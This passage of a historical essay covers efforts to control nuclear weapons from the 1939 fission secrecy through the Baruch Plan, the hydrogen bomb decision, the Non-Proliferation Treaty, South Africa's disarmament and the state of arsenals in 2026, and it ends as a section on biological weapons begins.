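Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time, so an agreement between the two would have been enough to keep that one result secret. The French refused partly because they believed that scientists everywhere were doing the same work and would also have to keep their results secret. The secrecy would probably not have lasted long, however, since the discovery of fission was public and other physicists could have repeated the work.

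A second attempt to keep fission research secret went better. After war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. Louis Turner of Princeton also held back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later called plutonium, that would itself undergo fission.

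In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step towards plutonium. Others as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that he chaired, which would circulate sensitive papers privately and publish them later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee was censoring all American fission research without government involvement.

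Breit's plan needed the cooperation of only one country, and he could reach most of its physicists through a few editors. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, a leading Berkeley physicist, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier.

Weart thinks publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German army officials knew purer carbon might work but expected heavy water to be cheaper. If so, the American secret mattered less.

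Keeping fission research out of journals denied Germany some useful details, but it also gave the Soviet Union a sign that others were taking the bomb seriously. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. By then Soviet spies were also obtaining British reports on the subject.

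### A race against a bomb that did not exist

In the spring of 1940, two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need only a small quantity of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. They did not know whether Germany was working on such a weapon. In a memorandum to the British government, they argued that no shelter could protect people from it and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one. They therefore urged Britain to start work on a bomb at once, even if it never meant to attack with it.

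In 1942 the United States committed itself to a full effort to build an atomic bomb, and it had spent about $2 billion by the end of the war. Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The only international agreement on the bomb in those years was one the United States and Britain made at Quebec in 1943. They agreed that neither would use the bomb against anyone, or tell others about it, without the other's consent. They did not tell the Soviet Union, their wartime ally.

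In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist. The papers indicated that the Germans were still experimenting with reactors and were far from building a bomb. The team confirmed this the following spring, when it reached the main German laboratory.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work on the bomb to deter Hitler. He was part of the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed it. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their project, and he left that December. In a 1985 essay he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared that leaving would hurt their careers. Rotblat is the only scientist known to have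 left the project on moral grounds.

Other scientists may not have known what he knew. The Alsos findings were secret, and in June 1945 a group in Chicago wrote that they had feared German achievements "to the last day of the European war". The government could have waited at this point, since the stated reason for the race was gone and no other country was close to a bomb. But it never asked its scientists whether to stop, and by then it was still at war with Japan and its plants were about to deliver material for a bomb.

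### Two appeals before Hiroshima

Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, argued that the Soviet Union would soon learn of the bomb in any case. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell Stalin that they were building it, without technical details, while the three countries were still allies. Talks on control could then begin before anyone had a bomb to threaten with. Bohr saw Winston Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Franklin Roosevelt received him more warmly in August, but in September the two leaders rejected the idea of telling the world about the project and ordered inquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians.

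The Soviets already knew part of the secret that Stalin's allies were protecting. Telling Stalin that the project existed would have taught him nothing new about the weapon, so it would have done little harm, though it might have done little good either. He might have learned, however, that his allies were willing to discuss it.

On 1 June 1945, a committee advising the US government concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Ten days later, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) made the opposing case. Its seven signatories, who included Szilard, worked at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. They thought that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, and that the Soviet Union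 was too large to lack uranium. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. A surprise attack, they argued, would make it hard for the United States to persuade anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. If international agreement was unlikely, they thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would prove to every other government that the bomb worked. Without that proof, rivals would have to decide whether to spend vast sums on a weapon that might not work.

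A scientific panel that included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, replied on 16 June that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. Within the month, Stalin had put his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and close to the Chicago scientists' forecast.

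### A plan for international ownership

Governments agreed on the goal almost at once, though not on how to reach it. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously set up a commission to propose how to eliminate atomic weapons and ensure that countries used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes.

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) produced the first detailed American plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. David Lilienthal chaired the group, which advised a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, so the plan became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

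The consultants began with the weakness of inspection. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, so a country could run one openly and divert some of the plutonium to bombs. Inspectors would have to police each government's intentions for a lawful plant. The consultants concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security while rival nations owned such plants.

They therefore proposed to take every "intrinsically dangerous" activity out of national control. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and thorium and run the plants that could make bomb material. Countries could still use radioactive tracers and small research reactors.

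Ownership would make violations easier to recognise. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to find out where the ore is going. If only the Authority may mine uranium or run reactors, any other mine or reactor is a violation, whatever its owner intends. The Authority would also do its own research, including research on explosives, because the consultants thought that an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise new methods of evasion.

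A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its soil, so the Authority would distribute plants and stockpiles among nations to prevent any one country from seizing most of them. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains, a seizure would clearly signal warlike intent, and other countries would have time to respond, if necessary by making bombs in the plants on their own territory.

The plan would have provided warning without making bombs impossible, and it would even have given countries a faster way to build one. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, said that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized an international plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

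The consultants insisted that control of raw materials come first. They left much of the remaining timetable to negotiation, including when the United States would give up its bombs and plants. They also told their American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would still have the plants on its soil and be in a favourable position. The same passage could give a Soviet reader a reason to refuse the plan.

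### Baruch, Gromyko and the vote

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), which Baruch delivered as a speech on 14 June, kept the international authority and its control over dangerous activities. It also called for "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment of violators. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto punishment in the Security Council, so Baruch asked them to give up the veto for violations of the atomic agreement.

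He was also firmer about the order of steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Harry Truman refused any agreement that would eliminate American nuclear weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order on 19 June. *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that month, describes his draft treaty, under which countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations. Only the United States had any stocks. Gromyko offered separate talks on controlling peaceful uses, and enforcement would remain with the Security Council, where the Soviet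 Union had a veto.

Gromyko also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to *Atomic Energy Control*, another press report. In a telegram published by the State Department, the US embassy in Moscow called his proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said inspection was the basic issue.

The two sides moved a little closer by the end of 1946. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that Gromyko accepted majority decisions in the everyday work of an inspection body but rejected punishment without a veto, which he said contradicted the Charter. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

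Ten votes out of twelve were not enough without the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb. The report also had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, considers the plan to have effectively failed by early 1947, though talks continued into 1948.

### Could any plan have passed?

There is good evidence that Stalin would have refused any version of the plan. His own programme was under way before the talks began. The Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations carefully without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. The plan would also have let foreign officials prospect, mine and run plants inside a police state.

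American support for international control was also limited. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) found that radical schemes for control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical". A government can gain credit for a generous offer that it expects its rival to refuse.

Those who blame the terms and the timing point out that the plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs until some later stage, which other countries might help to define. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews a study by Boudreaux and colleagues which concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz also reports that Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the loss of support to the emerging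 Cold War, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The United States also tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was meeting.

Baruch's veto clause probably did more harm than good. If a great power broke the agreement, the others could punish it only by force or something close to it, and a Security Council vote would do little to help. The commission noted in its report that a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence, which no veto can remove. Acheson thought the clause added nothing but provocation. It also gave Gromyko a respectable legal ground for refusing.

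But dropping the clause would not have settled who had to disarm first. The Americans would not give up their bombs before inspection worked, and the Soviet government would not admit inspectors while the Americans had bombs. By June 1946, probably no wording could have solved this. Bohr had wanted to raise the subject in 1944, when neither side had a bomb to give up, so his proposal is more likely to have been a missed opportunity. It might have failed too, since Stalin had his own reasons to want the weapon, but trying it would have done little harm.

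### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly and revived an older idea that scientists called the "Super", a bomb that uses the heat of an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen. In a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked Truman whether to develop a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

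The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October 1949 to consider the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power, because engineers could keep adding cheap fuel. None of the members present favoured an all-out effort to build it, but they did not oppose nuclear arms in general. In the same report, they recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material.

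Six members signed a majority statement that the United States should never build the Super, whatever others did. They wrote that it might become a "weapon of genocide". They thought an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviet Union used a Super, American atomic bombs could inflict comparable damage in return.

In a separate annex, Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but made the American commitment depend on other countries. They wanted Truman to invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test this way, when its aircraft collected radioactive debris over the Pacific.

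The proposal avoided the main difficulties of 1946. Nobody would have to open a mine or hand over a plant, and neither side yet had a hydrogen bomb to destroy. The whole committee accepted the technical fact that nobody could be confident of a design without exploding it, so a ban on tests would have come close to a ban on the weapon.

A country could still have done its theoretical work in secret and then broken the pledge with a single test. The warning from that test would have depended on the device. The first American device weighed about 80 tons, and 16 months passed before the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. The first Soviet bomb of comparable design was dropped from an aircraft in its first full test, which would have left other countries much less time to respond. Fermi and Rabi relied on the existing stock of atomic bombs to make up for the short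 warning.

Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told that they could, and ended the meeting within minutes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014) quotes his public statement, in which he said that defending the country was part of his responsibility as commander in chief. The United States never proposed the Fermi–Rabi pledge to the Soviet Union.

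The thermonuclear weapon Truman approved was still an idea. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) stated that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible. Early in 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam devised the design that worked. In 1952, another panel under Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first test and seeking an agreement not to test at all, but the government again went ahead.

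| Date | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | First American thermonuclear device, too heavy to use as a weapon | 10.4 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | First Soviet bomb with thermonuclear fuel, in layers inside a fission bomb | About 0.4 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet two-stage bomb, similar in principle to the American design | 1.6 megatons |

Herbert York, a physicist who had worked on the American programme, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the advisory committee had been basically correct to recommend restraint. Even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead alone, he argued, American atomic bombs would have protected the United States while it caught up. In November 1952 the United States tested an atomic bomb of half a megaton, more powerful than the bomb the Soviet Union tested the following August.

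Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, doubted that American restraint would have achieved anything. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on. Sakharov had joined the Soviet thermonuclear project in 1948, well before Truman's decision. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated.

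York and Sakharov could both be right, because York was asking whether the United States could safely have waited and Sakharov was asking whether the Soviet Union would have waited too. If both were right, the United States could have held back safely, but this would probably have delayed the weapon by only a few years. But Stalin died in March 1953, more than two years before the Soviet Union had a two-stage bomb. After a delay of a few years, different leaders would have decided whether to test one, and nobody knows whether they would have accepted the pledge.

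## How far the spread of nuclear weapons has been contained

In March 1963, four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President John F. Kennedy told reporters that month that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer, he raised the figure to as many as 25 at some point in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

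Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his forecast assumed that such efforts would fail, so the number today does not simply prove him wrong. His advisers were also pessimistic. In the magazine Asterisk, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at Longview Philanthropy, describes a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara expected eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By that year China and Israel had them. India and South Africa built them later, and the other four never did. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not on the list, also built nuclear weapons.

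Forecasters at the time mostly thought the barrier to building a bomb was technical, and they could see it falling. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making a bomb once it physically could. Canada was arguably an exception, since it took part in the wartime project and soon ran a large reactor but built no bomb. The technical barrier did fall. According to Asterisk, about two dozen countries keep some capacity to build nuclear weapons as a hedge but have not built them.

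### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

More than twenty years passed between the failure of the Baruch Plan and a general agreement on who could have nuclear weapons. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union, which had blocked each other in 1946, shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. They led the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

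Under the treaty, countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons. They promise not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check their civilian nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology.

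These terms favour the countries that already had the bomb, but a country without one could still gain by accepting them. If it wanted a bomb mainly because its neighbour might build one, it was in a stag hunt, and inspections gave it reason to expect the neighbour to hold back too. Argentina and Brazil, for example, ran nuclear programmes with military potential. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and both joined the treaty later that decade.

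The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A government can therefore build nuclear plants and train engineers as a member and then withdraw.

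The table lists the nine countries that have nuclear weapons now. The warhead numbers are estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) and include retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled.

| Country | First test | Position under the treaty | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | May keep its weapons | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1949 | May keep its weapons | 5,420 |
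| Britain | 1952 | May keep its weapons | 225 |
| France | 1960 | May keep its weapons; joined in 1992 | 370 |
| China | 1964 | May keep its weapons; joined in 1992 | 620 |
| India | 1974 | Never joined | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Never joined | 170 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 60 |
| Israel | None confirmed | Never joined | 90 |

### Fissile material as a chokepoint

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, neither of which can be mined in usable form. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to below 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. To get plutonium, a country needs a reprocessing plant that separates it from used reactor fuel. At the peak, 45,000 people worked on building the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State, according to MacKenzie's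 *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on the sociology of technology. Later plants were smaller, but they still needed special equipment that few companies made.

Fissile material is a chokepoint because every nuclear weapon needs it and few can provide it. Controlling it also lets governments offer other countries nuclear power without the means to build a bomb. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) says that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. It describes bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. That overstates the separation between civilian and military technology, since France reprocesses spent fuel for its power stations, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs.

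The Non-Proliferation Treaty left such plants in national hands and relied on inspection, which *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had judged inadequate. Each member declares its nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and check that what enters a plant matches what leaves. They aim to detect missing material early enough for other countries to respond.

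This system was weak because inspectors saw mainly what governments declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but accepting it is voluntary. About 140 countries have, by Asterisk's count. Even strict inspection can't stop a member from openly building an enrichment plant that would bring it close to a weapon.

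Exporting countries added their own controls after India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on guidelines for sensitive exports. They did not need the consent of the buyers, or of most of the world, because a few countries made nearly all the equipment. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment work, evaded the controls and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But the controls made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and gave intelligence agencies purchases to watch for.

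### Allies, sanctions and air strikes

The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia, which gave them less reason to want their own bomb. It could also threaten to withdraw that promise. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The US government warned South Korea that the alliance was at risk and pressed France not to sell it a reprocessing plant. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and gave up the purchase the following year. The Soviet Union also kept its allies from building nuclear weapons.

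The UN Security Council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, but North Korea still got the bomb. Asterisk describes the record of sanctions in such hard cases as mixed but credits the threat of them with deterring other countries. That deterrent effect is plausible but difficult to confirm, because a government deterred by the threat never comes under sanctions.

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor. The raid on Iraq may have removed the planned source of plutonium, and MacKenzie notes that the Iraqis had to concentrate on enriching uranium, which is generally considered much harder. They still had no bomb ten years later. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued from Iraqi sources that the raid also turned a hesitant effort into a determined and secret one.

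Giving up nuclear weapons or programmes has not always made countries safer. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. All three handed over the warheads in return for economic help and security assurances. Russia gave Ukraine one of those assurances, then invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons.

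### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It mined uranium and developed its own enrichment process, so exporters could not deny it the material. Stumpf (1995), of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, traced the programme from early work on explosives for peaceful purposes to a nuclear deterrent. A US intelligence report dated the formal start of the weapons programme to 1973, while F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended it, spoke of a decision in 1974, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

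In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted preparations for an underground nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and several governments pressed South Africa to cancel the test. South Africa closed the site, then built six weapons without a full test.

South Africa's apartheid government was increasingly isolated, and its army was fighting Soviet-armed forces and Cuban troops in Angola. Nuclear weapons were of little use in that war. South African officials later said they had planned to reveal the weapons if the country faced defeat, hoping Western powers would step in. In 1988 Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops and South Africa agreed to let neighbouring Namibia become independent. When de Klerk took office in 1989, the threat was fading and the weapons hindered better relations with the West. He ordered the programme closed. Critics have also suspected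 that white leaders did not want to leave a bomb to a government led by the African National Congress.

South Africa took the weapons apart in secret before it let inspectors in. It joined the treaty on 10 July 1991 and concluded an inspection agreement that September, according to Arms Control Today's *South Africa reveals it had six nuclear weapons until 1990*. The inventory it gave the IAEA did not mention weapons. The inspectors' first report in 1992 did not mention a weapons programme either, though it noted "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 figures for two enrichment plants, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard University. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons on 24 March 1993.

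The IAEA then added nuclear weapons specialists to its team, as the inspectors von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos recalled. South Africa had destroyed programme records, which made it harder to work out how much bomb material it had produced, but officials let inspectors read thousands of pages of other documents. In August 1994 the IAEA confirmed that South Africa had dismantled all six weapons and a partly built seventh, according to South African History Online.

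The inspectors succeeded largely because the government wanted them to. Their measurements had shown that something was wrong with the uranium figures, but de Klerk disclosed the weapons. The inspectors would have had a much harder time with a government that was still hiding a bomb. South Africa also kept its highly enriched uranium, under inspection, so it did not give up everything it would need to build weapons again.

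South Africa built nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the government gave them up mainly because the country's security and politics had changed. But the treaty gave President de Klerk an accepted way to show other countries that the weapons were gone. This made disarmament more valuable to him, because he could exchange it for normal relations with them.

### How much was governance?

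The number of nuclear states would probably be fairly small even without a treaty. Most countries have no enemy that a bomb would deter and have never tried to build one. Sweden worked seriously towards a bomb and had no formal ally to protect it, but it gave up in the 1960s, largely because a small arsenal would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces and might have made it a target. Many of the treaty's members also gave up something they did not want, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them.

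Cost alone only partly explains which countries have built nuclear weapons. North Korea built them despite being one of the world's poorest countries, and Zulfikar Ali Bhutto of Pakistan said his people would eat grass if they had to in order to get the bomb. Germany and Japan could have afforded one far more easily but have not built one. Cost is also partly a result of governance, because export controls, sanctions and the risk of an air strike all make a programme more expensive. A country's lack of interest in the bomb may also result from governance, such as an ally's protection or inspections of its neighbour.

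The best evidence that outside pressure mattered comes from governments that started work on a bomb and then stopped, such as South Korea and Taiwan. The United States shut down Taiwan's programme in 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA defected. The small number of new nuclear states since India's test is also consistent with outside pressure having mattered. In 1975 the CIA listed ten more countries that might go nuclear, according to Asterisk, but only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built weapons since.

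Governance therefore probably kept several countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, perhaps ten or more if each new nuclear state would have prompted its neighbours to follow. It is unlikely to be the only reason that just nine countries have these weapons while a hundred or more never tried to build them. Two superpowers and a few nuclear exporters formed a large enough coalition to achieve much of this restraint, and the wider treaty made their pressure more legitimate and easier to accept.

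### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disputed the common belief that the bomb cannot be uninvented. They argued that designing one depends on tacit knowledge, which fades without practice. If all work stopped for perhaps two generations, later designers would have to reinvent much of the weapon, even if they had the old documents.

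In interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, designers insisted that computer programs could not replace human judgment. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers. One interviewee recalled that during the pause in testing that began in 1958, people started to believe their calculations, especially the younger ones, because there were no tests to prove them wrong.

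MacKenzie and Spinardi also used historical evidence. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six good physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Los Alamos ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000, because turning the physics into a working device raised engineering problems that nobody had foreseen. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the American design, even though a spy had supplied a detailed description. The delay says less than it seems to about how hard the design was to copy, since much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war.

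A later American case supports them better. In the 2000s the government wanted to make more of a classified material for an ageing warhead and found that it no longer knew how. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and nearly everyone with the expertise had retired or left. Engineers eventually made the material again, after delays and at a cost of many millions of dollars.

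An experiment in the 1960s seems to suggest the opposite. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one from public sources alone. It was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know what an unnamed "Nth" country could do. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left the following year. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with their supervisors only in writing so that facial expressions would not give anything away.

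The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that the team finished in 1967 with a design the laboratory judged credible. One of the physicists later said he was told the explosion would have been on the same order as Hiroshima's.

Nobody built the weapon, so the physicists never needed the workshop skills that had caused so much trouble at Los Alamos. Experienced designers also judged their work, whereas a new nuclear state would have to trust its own calculations or carry out a test. James Frank, a weapons designer who edited the project's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Still, they produced the design without an apprenticeship, which suggests that MacKenzie and Spinardi's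 argument is stronger for making a weapon than for designing one on paper.

The experiment also suggested that fissile material was the main obstacle. Its planners assumed that a country would need several hundred workers and would spend most of its money producing the material, with plants costing about $60 million.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged limits to their argument. Designers would still know that a bomb is possible, which would encourage them to keep trying. People in the nuclear power industry and in conventional weapons work would still have some of the skills. A government or terrorist group might settle for a crude weapon, which would not require most of the expertise behind a modern arsenal. They therefore thought that uninvention would also require tight control of fissile material and governments that believed themselves safer without the bomb.

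Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear arsenal as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, all of which a country would have to undo to disarm. The loss of skills could then help keep a disarmed world from rearming, because any country that tried to rebuild its arsenal would need more time and be easier to catch. But the skills would begin to fade only once the nuclear states had stopped work on their weapons, and none of the nine is about to stop.

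### The arsenals in 2026

The number of nuclear weapons has been much harder to limit than the number of countries that have them. According to Asterisk, the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 57,000 when the Cold War ended. Arms control treaties and the end of their rivalry led to deep cuts, and the world total is now about 12,187. But *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that roughly 9,745 of these are in military stockpiles for potential use, about 130 more than a year earlier.

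SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed countries are modernising their arsenals. SIPRI expects the world's total number of warheads to start rising again, because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads more slowly while countries deploy new ones faster. China's arsenal is growing fastest, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said he had ordered an increase in France's.

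New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Russia offered to respect the limits for another year. At a conference of Non-Proliferation Treaty members that spring, Russia and China were still urging the United States to consider the offer, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

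That conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. One important disagreement, among several, was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection.

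Governments have used negotiation, sanctions, inspections and military force to try to keep Iran from building nuclear weapons. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, far beyond what power stations need. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

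The attacks heavily damaged Iran's plants, but they could not remove what its engineers know, and they left the IAEA with less information about the remaining uranium. They may also have made inspection less attractive to other countries, which can now see that it does not protect a site from attack.

Limiting the number of nuclear states has not removed the danger from those that exist. SIPRI estimates that countries keep between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both governments took steps to avoid escalation. Neither country belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in any case does not forbid a country with nuclear weapons to use them.

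## Biological weapons, a ban without inspection

Biological weapons, which spread disease deliberately, require nothing as easy to restrict as the fissile material in a nuclear bomb. They are made from living organisms, which multiply, and with equipment that vaccine makers also use. Nearly every country has agreed to ban them anyway, but no inspectors check that countries comply.

Countries developed biological weapons decades before they banned them. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, they agreed not to use chemical or biological weapons in war, but they remained free to develop and stockpile them, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, spread disease in China in the 1930s and 1940s, killing at least thousands of people. By the end of the Second World War, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union also had biological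 weapons programmes.

### Why the United States gave them up

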